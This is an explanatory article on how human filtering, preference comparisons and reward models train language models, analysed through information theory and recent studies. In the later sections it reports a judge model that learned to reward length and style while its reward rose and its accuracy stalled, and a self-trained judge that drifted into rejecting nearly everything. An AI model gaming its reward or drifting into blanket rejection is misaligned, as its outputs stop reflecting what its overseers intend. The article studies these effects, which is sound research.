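# Human filtering and preference data as sources of new information for training language models

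## How language models are trained and where human judgements enter

Human filtering and preference data are two ways of using people's judgements to train a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. In filtering, a person reads text that a model has produced and chooses which pieces to use for training. In a preference comparison, the person reads two answers to the same question and says which is better. The person writes nothing in either case. Both practices belong to a family of methods usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the origins of RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

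Human judgements matter more as developers train on more synthetic data, meaning text that a model produced. A model that trains only on its own outputs gains no new facts about the world from them, a consequence of the data processing inequality. A person who picks one output over another may draw on information the model never had, such as the original document, professional training, or knowledge of what they wanted from the answer. Working out how much a model can learn from these choices requires a rough understanding of how training works and how to measure information in bits.

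### From text to a base model

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training runs the model over a large collection of web pages, books and code, and adjusts its internal numbers (the parameters) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the penalty is large when that probability is low. The resulting model, called a base model, has usually been trained on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*.

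To produce text, the computer draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and repeats. This is sampling. Because the draw is random, one prompt can yield many different answers. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

All later training changes this distribution over answers.

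A base model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, gave the right name and then went on to name the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training as an assistant, also gave the right name, added the dates of the president's two terms, and stopped.

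Next-token prediction also favours imitation of whatever people wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong one of two synonyms, and that it pushes the model to give probability to poor human writing as well as good.

### Two ways to change the probabilities

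Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, each one a prompt with an answer worth imitating. The penalty is still −log p. Lambert's *Lecture 2* describes the usual practice, in which only the answer's tokens count towards the penalty and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) is ten to a hundred times smaller than in the original training. The examples can come from people, from another model, or from the same model after someone has removed the bad ones.

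Reinforcement learning needs scores but no example answers. The model being trained, called the policy, samples an answer, and a person or program scores it. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with above-average scores more probable and those with below-average scores less probable. This cycle repeats with new samples. In RLHF, one score normally covers the whole answer, so the algorithm has no direct information about which sentences raised or lowered it.

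If every kept answer scores 1 and every discarded answer scores 0, the first step of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithm moves the parameters, on average, in the same direction as fine-tuning on the kept answers. Unlike this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning then keeps sampling from the changed policy, and it can use finer scores than 0 and 1, including negative scores that make bad answers less likely.

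### One prompt, eight answers

Take the prompt "Why do we have leap years? Answer in two sentences." and suppose that eight samples from a model come out like this:

- A is correct and clear.
- B is correct but runs to five sentences.
- C gets the reason right but claims that every fourth year is a leap year, without exception.
- D claims that the Earth takes 366 days to go round the Sun.
- E contains no answer, only three more quiz questions.
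- F is correct and clear, and mentions the exception for most century years.
- G is correct, after some praise for the question.
- H blames the Moon.

On the keep-or-discard route, a person reads all eight answers and keeps A and F. The filter's acceptance rate, α, is the share of outputs it keeps, which here is 2/8 or 25%. A and F go into a fine-tuning set with the kept answers to thousands of other prompts. After fine-tuning, the model produces answers like A and F more often for this prompt and, if all goes well, for similar ones. The model wrote every word of those answers, and the person contributed only the choice of which to keep. The set doesn't record why the person discarded D or G.

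On the comparison route, the person ranks the answers instead, say F, A, G, C, B, D, H, E. A ranking of eight answers gives 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 comparisons of the form "for this prompt, F is better than D". Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected data this way for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, with four to nine answers per ranking. The 28 comparisons carry less information than 28 separate judgements, because some follow from others. If F beats A and A beats G, then F beats G. This overlap made the reward model overfit after a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt together.

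Developers use the comparisons to train that reward model, which is typically a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a predicted probability that the judge prefers the first answer. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the policy generates a ninth answer about leap years, which nobody has read. If the reward model gives it 1.9 and a tenth answer −0.7, the algorithm makes the ninth more likely and the tenth less likely. The algorithm can also use prompts for which no person has judged any answers. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels in this last stage.

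A keep-or-discard verdict is absolute and a comparison is relative, which matters when all the answers are bad. A person who filters can throw out all eight. A ranking always has a top, and Lambert, in *Preference Data*, stresses that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives next to it. Had all eight answers blamed the Moon, the best-written of them would still have won its comparisons. (A reward model can learn something from such a ranking, about clarity for instance, but not the reason for leap years.)

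In practice, developers combine these routes. The most common combination is rejection sampling, in which the policy generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developers fine-tune the policy on the best. People's judgements then reach the policy only through the reward model. Developers can also choose the best answers in different ways. Lambert's *Rejection Sampling* gives an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. Keeping the top answer to each prompt gives one training example per prompt, while keeping the five highest-scoring answers overall gives two examples for the third prompt and none for the fifth. The selection rule therefore determines which prompts appear in the training data as well as which answers. Another variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward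 model.

### History and present practice

The modern form of training on human comparisons began outside language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots without a hand-written formula for success. Scoring everything an agent did would have taken people far too much time, so contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, spending three to five seconds on each judgement. A reward function learned from these comparisons then scored the agents' behaviour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and about an hour of it was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. Judges preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written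 originals 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Part of the gain came from longer summaries. InstructGPT extended the method to general instructions in 2022, before ChatGPT came out at the end of that year. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for fine-tuning and ranked outputs for some 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a base model more than a hundred times its size.

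At that time people were the only reliable source of both good answers and good feedback. Model-written answers have since largely replaced human ones in fine-tuning sets, according to Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, which describes practice as of 2026. Strong models now write better answers than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. The evidence on preference data is mixed. In academic studies, comparisons by a model train assistants about as well as comparisons by people, and a human judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. Yet the leading companies still pay for human preferences and treat them as a competitive advantage. This shows what the companies believe, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Lambert knows of no study that has established the right balance of human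 and model preferences across a broad range of tasks, and the companies have not disclosed the proportions used for their latest models.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while a model's judgements are consistent but biased. Averaging over many labels tends to reduce the noise but not the bias. For mathematics and code, developers often need neither kind of judge because a program can check the answer, and this kind of training has grown quickly since 2024. People remain important for setting the ground truth in evaluations and for work at the limits of what models can do.

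### Counting information in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin came up heads. More generally, an event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits when it happens, which is 1 bit for heads on a fair coin. If a biased coin lands heads 10% of the time, heads carries 3.32 bits and tails only 0.15, because tails was expected.

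Entropy is the average of these amounts over all outcomes:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The biased coin has an entropy of 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits, because its heads are very informative but rare. The same calculation applies to a judge who keeps or discards outputs. Each verdict has at most 1 bit of entropy, and about 0.47 bits if the judge keeps one output in ten.

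Entropy measures how unpredictable a thing is, and says nothing of whether it tells us about anything else. For that one needs mutual information, the average drop in uncertainty about X that comes from learning Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a witness reports the result, correctly 90% of the time. The report reduces the uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. A perfect witness would provide the full bit, while one who guesses at random would provide none, even though the random reports themselves still have 1 bit of entropy.

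KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

Going from the fair coin (Q) to the 10% coin (P) gives 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 + 0.9 × log₂ 1.8, again about 0.53 bits. This matches the witness example because mutual information equals the average KL divergence between one's beliefs after the report and one's beliefs before it. The order of the two distributions matters, since going from the 10% coin to the fair one gives 0.74 bits.

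For language models, P is usually the policy after training and Q the model it started from. If training has made some answer eight times as probable as it was, the log ratio for that answer is 3 bits, and the KL divergence is the average of such log ratios over the answers that the new policy produces. (Machine learning papers mostly use natural logarithms; dividing by 0.693 converts their figures to bits.) Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this quantity from the reward:

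reward = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π₀ the fine-tuned model at the start and β a number that sets the strength of the penalty. They gave two reasons for it. The penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and it keeps the outputs similar to those on which the reward model trained, where its scores are most likely to agree with what a person would have said.

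## When training on a model's own outputs can add information

Language models often improve when trained on text that a language model generated. This is puzzling if no calculation on training data can add facts about the world to that data. The improvement is easy to explain when a stronger model generates examples for a weaker one, because the weaker model picks up information the stronger one already contained. It is harder to explain how a model could gain anything from its own outputs.

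Training on a model's own outputs only sometimes adds information. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, cite large gains in geometry, formal proof and programming, but also models that deteriorated as they trained repeatedly on their own text. They attribute the gains to something outside the model, such as a proof checker or a fixed set of grading rules, that influenced the training.

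### The closed loop

The argument involves three quantities. X is the task, meaning whatever determines which answers are right, and it counts as unknown. For example, X could be a shop's return period, which is either 14 or 30 days, and someone who has read nothing about the shop should think both equally likely. D is the training data. Z is the trained model, which training computes from D and from random numbers R that set the starting parameters, the order of the data and the sampled outputs.

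The one substantive premise is that the task affects the model only through the data. Someone who already knows D learns nothing more about X by inspecting Z:

I(X;Z | D) = 0

The rest follows from the chain rule, which splits the information that D and Z jointly carry about X into two parts. One can count D first or Z first:

I(X;D,Z) = I(X;D) + I(X;Z | D)

I(X;D,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D | Z)

Both lines equal the same total, and the last term of the upper line is zero. Hence

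I(X;Z) = I(X;D) − I(X;D | Z) ≤ I(X;D)

because mutual information is never negative. This is the data processing inequality. The subtracted term, I(X;D | Z), is what the data contained about the task and the model failed to retain.

In a self-training loop, the current model Zₜ generates text, and training on that text produces the next model, Zₜ₊₁. If nothing else enters the loop, the task can affect the new model only through the old one, and the same steps give I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ). Li and colleagues call such a loop information-closed. If the shop's policy appears nowhere in the data, the first model and every later one contain 0 bits of information about it. After many rounds, the model may well produce one of the two policies with great confidence, but which one it produces doesn't depend on the shop's actual policy.

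The inequality allows a training loop that loses no information. To conclude that the model deteriorates, Li and colleagues also claim that finite samples and imperfect training normally lose some information in each round. That claim is plausible, but it is empirical and not part of the theorem.

### An outside signal

Now let a signal S influence the training, for example a person's verdicts on the outputs. The task can then affect the model through D and S together, and the chain rule gives

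I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D,S) = I(X;D) + I(X;S | D)

The signal S raises the upper bound by I(X;S | D), the information it adds about the task X beyond what the data D already contain. Li and colleagues call a loop open when this term is positive. For a single round of training, the bound is I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ) + I(X;S | Zₜ).

Suppose the model writes one answer with 14 days and one with 30, and a shop employee keeps the right one with 90% probability. As in the coin witness example, the employee's choice carries 0.53 bits about the policy, so the ceiling rises from 0 to 0.53 bits. The inequality doesn't determine how close the trained model comes to that ceiling, which depends on the training.

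The bounds for D and for Zₜ can differ. If the policy did appear on one web page in D but the model did not retain it, the employee's verdict gives the model information it lacks, even though D already contains it. The bound for Zₜ is therefore more useful for deciding whether people can teach a particular model anything.

A signal also has to stay outside. Li and colleagues trained a judge model to decide whether answers met a set of requirements. In one variant it had to infer the requirements from the conversation, and each round of training used its own earlier verdicts. Its acceptance rate fell round after round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers under review stayed the same. Each critique looked reasonable by itself. (Li and colleagues mention this as ongoing work and give no figures. The inequality also doesn't predict the direction of the drift, and a judge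 that came to accept everything would have fitted it equally well.)

Random errors in a judge's scores seem to do less harm than drift in its standard. The same researchers had another judge model score 1,000 answers against fixed requirements, 16 times each. All 16 scorings agreed on every requirement for only 24% of the answers, yet a policy trained on this judge's verdicts still improved on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers suggest that random errors largely cancel over many examples, while a shifting standard pushes the model steadily in one direction.

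Random sampling adds no information about the shop, even though it produces texts that nobody has seen before. The computer draws its random numbers without regard to the shop, so I(X;D,R) = I(X;D). Training on the samples without a judge leaves the model unchanged, on average. But sampling gives a judge different answers to choose from. If the model gave the 30-day answer every time, the employee could never keep the 14-day one.

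### Three meanings of "new"

People who disagree about whether training taught a model something new often mean different things by the word.

A model's weights (its parameters) may lack some information, such as the policy of a shop that doesn't appear in its training data. No prompt or amount of sampling will reveal that information, though a guess may be right by chance.

An answer may also be present but rare. If the model gives the right name in 1 sample out of 200, and training makes that answer almost certain, its log ratio is log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. This is usually called elicitation, since the model could already produce the text. But if nothing in the weights distinguishes the right name from the 199 wrong ones, the human who picks it out adds the information about which name is right, even though the model wrote every word.

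Finally, an answer may be uncomputed, meaning that it follows from information the model has but takes more calculation than the model normally does. The factors of a large number are an example. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that a mathematical problem with a unique answer determines that answer, so the answer has zero entropy given the problem. Counting the bits that training adds about the answer therefore doesn't measure the difficulty of working it out.

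### The objection from limited computing power

The main objection to the argument rests on answers that a model has not computed. Mutual information is defined as if the observer had unlimited computing power, which no real model has.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. With unlimited computing power one could decrypt them, so by Shannon's measure they are as informative about the enemy's plans as the plain text. To a reader who cannot break the cipher they are worthless. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use. In the notation of this section, the usable information in D about X is

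I_V(D→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | D)

where H_V(X | D) is the smallest average penalty, −log₂ p, that any predictor in V can reach when it sees D, and H_V(X) is the same without D. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose X is the result of a fair coin flip and D is a pair of binary digits. Each digit is random by itself, but the two match if the coin lands heads and differ if it lands tails. D then contains 1 bit of information about X, but an observer who can read only one digit gets no usable information. If a program compares the digits and writes down whether they match, the same observer can read that result instead and get the full bit, so computation has raised the usable information from 0 bits to 1.

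Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says the same effect is not a violation, because the transformation only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is only about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, which stayed at 1 bit throughout, and doesn't cover usable information.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what a computationally limited observer can learn from what merely looks random to it. Among all programs that run within a time limit, they choose the one that minimizes the sum of its own length and the average number of bits needed to encode the data using it. The program's length is the epiplexity of the data, a measure of learnable structure. The average number of bits needed for the encoding is the time-bounded entropy.

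By this measure, computation can create both randomness and structure. Finzi and colleagues prove, assuming that secure pseudorandom generators exist, that stretching a short random seed into a long string adds almost as many bits of time-bounded entropy as it adds digits, even though the Shannon entropy can't grow. They also trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 binary cells after 48 applications of a simple rule. The starting row determines the result, so the result's Shannon entropy given that row is zero under every rule. Yet the models learned rule 15 almost at once, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 with more computing power, acquiring the most structure from it. Something similar happens on a larger scale with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess from the rules and games against itself. Finzi and colleagues warn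 that epiplexity measures how much structure a model takes in, not whether that structure helps with any given task.

The objection succeeds for uncomputed answers and leaves absent information where it was. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, illustrate this with a row of n boxes, one of which holds a marker. After b looks, an observer has on average

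log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂ (n − b)

bits about the marker's position. With eight boxes, one look gives 0.54 bits, four give 2 and seven give all 3. More effort brings the observer closer to 3 bits but never past them. Zenil and colleagues accordingly distinguish a learner that searches further in fixed evidence from one that obtains new evidence by measurement or experiment. No search through last year's text will turn up a policy that the shop adopted this morning.

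This also exposes a weakness in the criterion of Li and colleagues. They count proof checkers as outside signals, but a proof checker's rules are public and probably appear in a large text collection. If D includes them, the checker's verdicts follow from D and the proposed proof, and I(X;S | D) is zero. Yet training with proof checkers works, because the checker contributes reliable computation. The criterion therefore needs to measure usable information instead of mutual information to cover mathematics and code. Human verdicts can contribute either computation or new information. Someone who marks a proof mostly saves the model work, but someone who knows what they wanted from an answer may supply information that can't be computed from D.

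### A judge who accepts at random

A judge who rates each answer by tossing a coin provides no information about the task. For reinforcement learning, Mao and colleagues prove that each reward has zero mutual information with correctness if it is independent of the question, the answer and the training so far.

Some models improve even when the rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

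In the simplest reinforcement learning algorithm, random rewards push equally in all directions, so the average first step is zero and a consistent gain must have some other source. Researchers have not settled what that source is. It may be clipping, a limit on the size of updates that may favour what the model already tends to do. The Qwen model may also have seen the test before. Given 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A third possible explanation is the strength of the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards mainly change how varied the outputs are.

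Mao and colleagues used newly generated arithmetic problems, so prior exposure is unlikely to explain all of the gains from random rewards. They applied correct and random rewards to versions of OLMo 2 7B saved at several points in its original training. At the end of the main phase, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random ones by 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens of more task-focused text, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points, from a starting accuracy of 13.5%. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59% and 77.5%. The effect was unstable, with the average change ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve checkpoints from this later phase.

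Since the rewards carried no information about correctness, these gains are elicitation of abilities the model already had. Picking the successful runs afterwards can add information, because it requires a test with known answers. Choosing one run in eight can add up to 3 bits. A rise in accuracy after training on human verdicts is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verdicts. A fair test would repeat the training with the verdicts shuffled.

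### A judge whose verdicts the model can predict

If the model could predict every verdict from its own weights, then I(X;S | Zₜ) would be zero. The purest case has no person in it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied models that sample several answers to a problem and reward whichever answer is most common. If p is the share of samples with the majority answer and β the strength of the KL penalty, a round of training carried to its optimum changes p to

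p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a majority of 60% grows to 80% and then to 92%, whether or not the answer is correct.

The experiments fit this. A small Qwen3 model at first did as well with majority votes as with the true answers, since its majority was often right. Later its accuracy fell while the vote-based reward went on rising, and even under the most stable settings the decline came after about 1,000 steps. When He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time, using a related confidence-based reward, 22 runs only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran a loop in which the system also writes its own questions. Accuracy peaked in round 4 of 15, one round after their measure of new content in the training text had reached zero. (The measure compares each round's text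 with the last, so it detects repetition and not a loss of information about the task.)

He et al. consider the eventual collapse a fundamental limit. That seems too strong, because models that started out confident never collapsed in the simulations in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026). However, this stability doesn't add any information about the world.

How predictable data is also depends on the computing power available to predict it. He and colleagues had models check their own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a sum is much easier than finding it, and rewarding models based on these checks worked far better than rewarding them for confidence. One model that already followed instructions well raised its score from just over 60% to more than 80%. By Shannon's measure, this loop takes in about as little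 outside information as the majority vote, but the checks helped with answers the model had not yet computed.

If a model could perfectly predict a person's verdicts, they would add no information about the task, although training on them could make the preferred answers more common. However, even if a model could predict quite well what a lawyer, a child and a comedian would each prefer, those predictions wouldn't determine whose preference it should follow. The developers' choice of judge would then add outside information, though perhaps only a few bits.

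### People who write only the prompts

People who write prompts but don't judge outputs can still add information to training, depending on what the information is about. A collection of real customers' questions shows what customers ask, and a prompt may also state a fact, such as a shop's new policy. But a bare question usually carries no information about which answer is correct. Training on a model's replies to such questions can therefore add information about what people want to know without adding any about whether the replies are true. The 31,000 unlabelled prompts in the last stage of InstructGPT's training contributed information about what people want to know.

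Prompts can elicit a lot without containing any facts. Mao and colleagues replaced their arithmetic questions with random tokens and again gave random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The prompts contained neither a problem nor an answer, so the gain can only have come from elicitation.

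### A stronger model as teacher

A stronger model acting as a teacher is an outside source for the student. If the teacher trained on other data, its outputs or grades can contain facts absent from the student's weights. If it trained on the same data but retained more of it, I(X;S | D) is zero but I(X;S | Zₜ) is positive, so the student can still learn. But teacher and student together form a closed loop, so the student cannot learn anything about the world that neither model already had.

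It is unclear how much of a student model's improvement comes from the teacher's knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* recommends that the student write answers and the teacher grade each token, because ordinary reinforcement learning yields a fixed number of bits per attempt, however long the attempt is. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that a model trained this way reached 70% on the AIME 2024 competition with 1,800 hours of GPU time instead of 17,920. But *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* finds substantial noise in the teacher's grades and attributes the gains mainly to suppressing improbable tokens. A method based on that finding also improved reasoning substantially without a teacher.

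### Whether coarse signals teach more efficiently

Li and colleagues, by contrast, claim that models learn more efficiently from coarse signals, such as right or wrong, than from detailed ones. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are acceptable, and these are spread evenly over 64 different texts. A judge who accepts or rejects each answer provides 1 bit per verdict. A judge who looks only for an exact match with one reference answer would find it once in 128 samples, so each verdict provides 0.07 bits on average.

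Li and colleagues generalise this by splitting the information in any signal in two. With Q for the question, Y for the output and [Y] for the class it belongs to (here, acceptable or not),

I(Y;S | Q) = I([Y];S | Q) + I(Y;S | [Y],Q)

The term with [Y] in place of Y measures information about the class, and the remainder measures information about which member of the class the output is. Here, efficiency means the share of the information that concerns the class. For accept-or-reject verdicts, efficiency is 100%.

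The exact-match judge is a poor stand-in for fine-tuning, though, because a model that trains on a reference answer gets the whole text. In the example, that text provides log₂ 128 = 7 bits, of which 1 narrows the options to the acceptable half and 6 identify one text among the 64 that remain. The reference is less efficient by the definition above, but it provides as much information about acceptability as an accept-or-reject verdict does, and far more on hard questions. If only one sample in 1,000 is acceptable, a verdict provides about 0.01 bits on average, while a reference answer provides about 10 bits that narrow the options to the acceptable set. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) treats the single score per answer as a bottleneck and proposes using the richer feedback that many testing environments already produce.

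*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) raises the question of why reinforcement learning works so well when a single yes-or-no reward provides so little information. Ordinary training can draw up to log V bits from every token, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Part of the answer may be that reinforcement learning elicits abilities the model already has. If a model gives a particular answer 1 time in 200, making that answer almost certain takes only 7.6 bits, and far fewer per question if the same change in behaviour helps with thousands of others.

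Li and colleagues are also most convincing on that last possibility. They cite a judge model that was trained on mathematics with only right-or-wrong labels and then did better on code, logic and general reasoning than judge models trained with rewards made for those fields. However, such labels don't record why a solution is right or wrong, and the model may infer the wrong reason. In another of their projects, the correct solutions all came from a model that produces long answers and the incorrect ones from a model that produces short answers, so the judge model learned to recognise length and style. Its reward kept rising and its written reasoning still appeared to be about mathematics, but its accuracy on balanced examples stopped improving. Accuracy began to rise again after they rebalanced the sources.

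## What a human filter adds to generated text

When a person accepts or rejects a model's answers, the resulting change in the training data is easy to calculate. For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model produces answer y, and let A be the set of answers the judge would accept. The acceptance rate α is the total probability of the answers in A. Throwing away everything else leaves the distribution

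π_A(y) = π(y) / α for answers in A, and 0 for all others

Statisticians call this rejection sampling. They use it to draw from a distribution that is hard to sample directly, by drawing from an easier one and discarding some of the draws. (Developers of language models use the name more loosely, and also apply it to keeping the best-scoring answers in a batch.)

Each accepted answer becomes 1/α times as probable as before, so its log ratio is log₂(1/α). Since that holds for every answer that remains, the average is the same:

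D(π_A‖π) = log₂(1/α)

In the leap-year example, the judge kept two answers out of eight. If the true acceptance rate for that prompt is 25%, the kept answers follow a distribution 2 bits away from the model's own.

These bits measure how far the filter moves the distribution, which can be a long way even if the judge knows nothing. A rule that keeps only answers with an even number of letters moves it by about 1 bit and teaches the model nothing about leap years. The formula also assumes the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text. If the judge instead accepts answer y with probability a(y), one has to subtract the average of log₂(1/a(y)) over the kept answers. For a judge who tosses a fair coin, this gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

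A yes-or-no filter doesn't change the proportions among acceptable answers. If nine in ten of the model's acceptable answers begin by praising the question, and the judge doesn't mind, nine in ten of the kept answers will begin that way too. To reproduce a target distribution exactly, the judge would have to accept each answer y with a probability proportional to target(y)/π(y), the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the model, and people can't estimate that ratio by reading.

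### Picking the best of N

Often the judge picks the best answer from a batch instead of applying a fixed standard. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out what this does to the distribution. Let u be the probability that a random answer from the model ranks no higher than y. If no single answer is very likely, u for one random answer can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, while u for the best of N has density N·u^(N−1). The average of ln u for the winner is −1/N, so the distribution moves by

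ln N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N nats

For N = 16 this is 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). But naming one answer out of 16 takes 4 bits, and a fixed threshold that accepts one answer in 16 also moves the distribution by 4 bits.

A threshold that keeps only the top sixteenth of what the model can produce moves the model further than keeping the best of every 16 random answers, because the best of 16 is in the top sixteenth only 64% of the time. In the other 36% of batches, no answer is good enough. The threshold rejects those batches entirely and makes up for them by keeping several answers from better ones.

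Choosing the best of 16 answers provides 4 bits of information. About 2.65 of those bits concern the winner's own quality, and the other 1.35 come from knowing that each of the 15 other answers is worse. A developer who fine-tunes on the winner alone discards those 1.35 bits, but preference comparisons between the winner and the losers retain them.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Picking the best of N can at most double the better output's probability, so the distribution never moves more than 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The same 1-bit limit applies to long answers if half of them are acceptable and the judge sees no further differences. The bound is close to the true value when the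 judge can rank all the answers and the same text rarely repeats in a batch.

### What the model never writes

A filter can keep only answers that the model generates. A language model can in principle generate almost any text, so the practical limit is the number of samples. If each sample has probability p of being acceptable, a batch of N independent samples contains at least one acceptable answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1/1,000, a batch of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing one, and it takes about 700 samples to reach a 50% chance.

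Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this into a definition. Take a target distribution of good answers and ask what share of them the model produces at most 1/N as often as the target does:

Cov_N = P[target(y) / π(y) ≥ N], with y drawn from the target

A low Cov_N means good coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a perfect judge, picking the best of roughly N samples falls short of the target's success rate by about Cov_N, up to constant factors. They also show that on a graph-reasoning task, their models' KL divergence from the training distribution, the usual measure of training progress, kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. This can happen because KL divergence averages log ratios, while a filter's usefulness depends on the extreme ones.

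Poor coverage does more harm when the judge makes mistakes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider any method that samples answers and scores them with an imperfect reward model. In the worst case its shortfall in quality is at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

where C is the average of target(y)/π(y) over the target's answers and ε² is the mean squared error of the scores on the model's answers. Four times the C means twice the shortfall. The reason is that ε² mostly reflects common answers. Scores for rare answers can be badly wrong without affecting it much, and when coverage is poor, the good answers are rare.

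Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model samples. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems. An automatic checker had judged the released models' answers during training. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts contributed a net gain of at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Some of this gain may still come from answers the starting model could already produce, because a solution with a 5% probability fails to appear in eight attempts about two times out of three. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the solutions.

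Training can even reduce coverage, the number of distinct problems a model solves when given many attempts at each. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) finds that correct solutions too rare to appear in the training batches tend to disappear. A trained model can then have lower coverage than its starting model, even if it is right more often on a single attempt.

### Selecting, editing and writing

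A person who edits a model's answers isn't limited to what the model is likely to generate. Suppose an answer is right except for one name, and the model produces the correct name once in a million samples. Someone who only selects among the model's answers would have to read a million of them on average to find the correct name. An editor can type the name, which supplies about 20 bits of information. A person who writes the whole answer supplies more bits, but most of them concern the wording.

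Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study people who correct the drafts of a writing or coding assistant for their own use. One edit gives a developer three kinds of training signal:

- The edited text is an example to imitate.
- The edited text and the draft form a preference comparison, with the edited text as the winner.
- The amount of editing is a cost, from which a model can learn to score other drafts.

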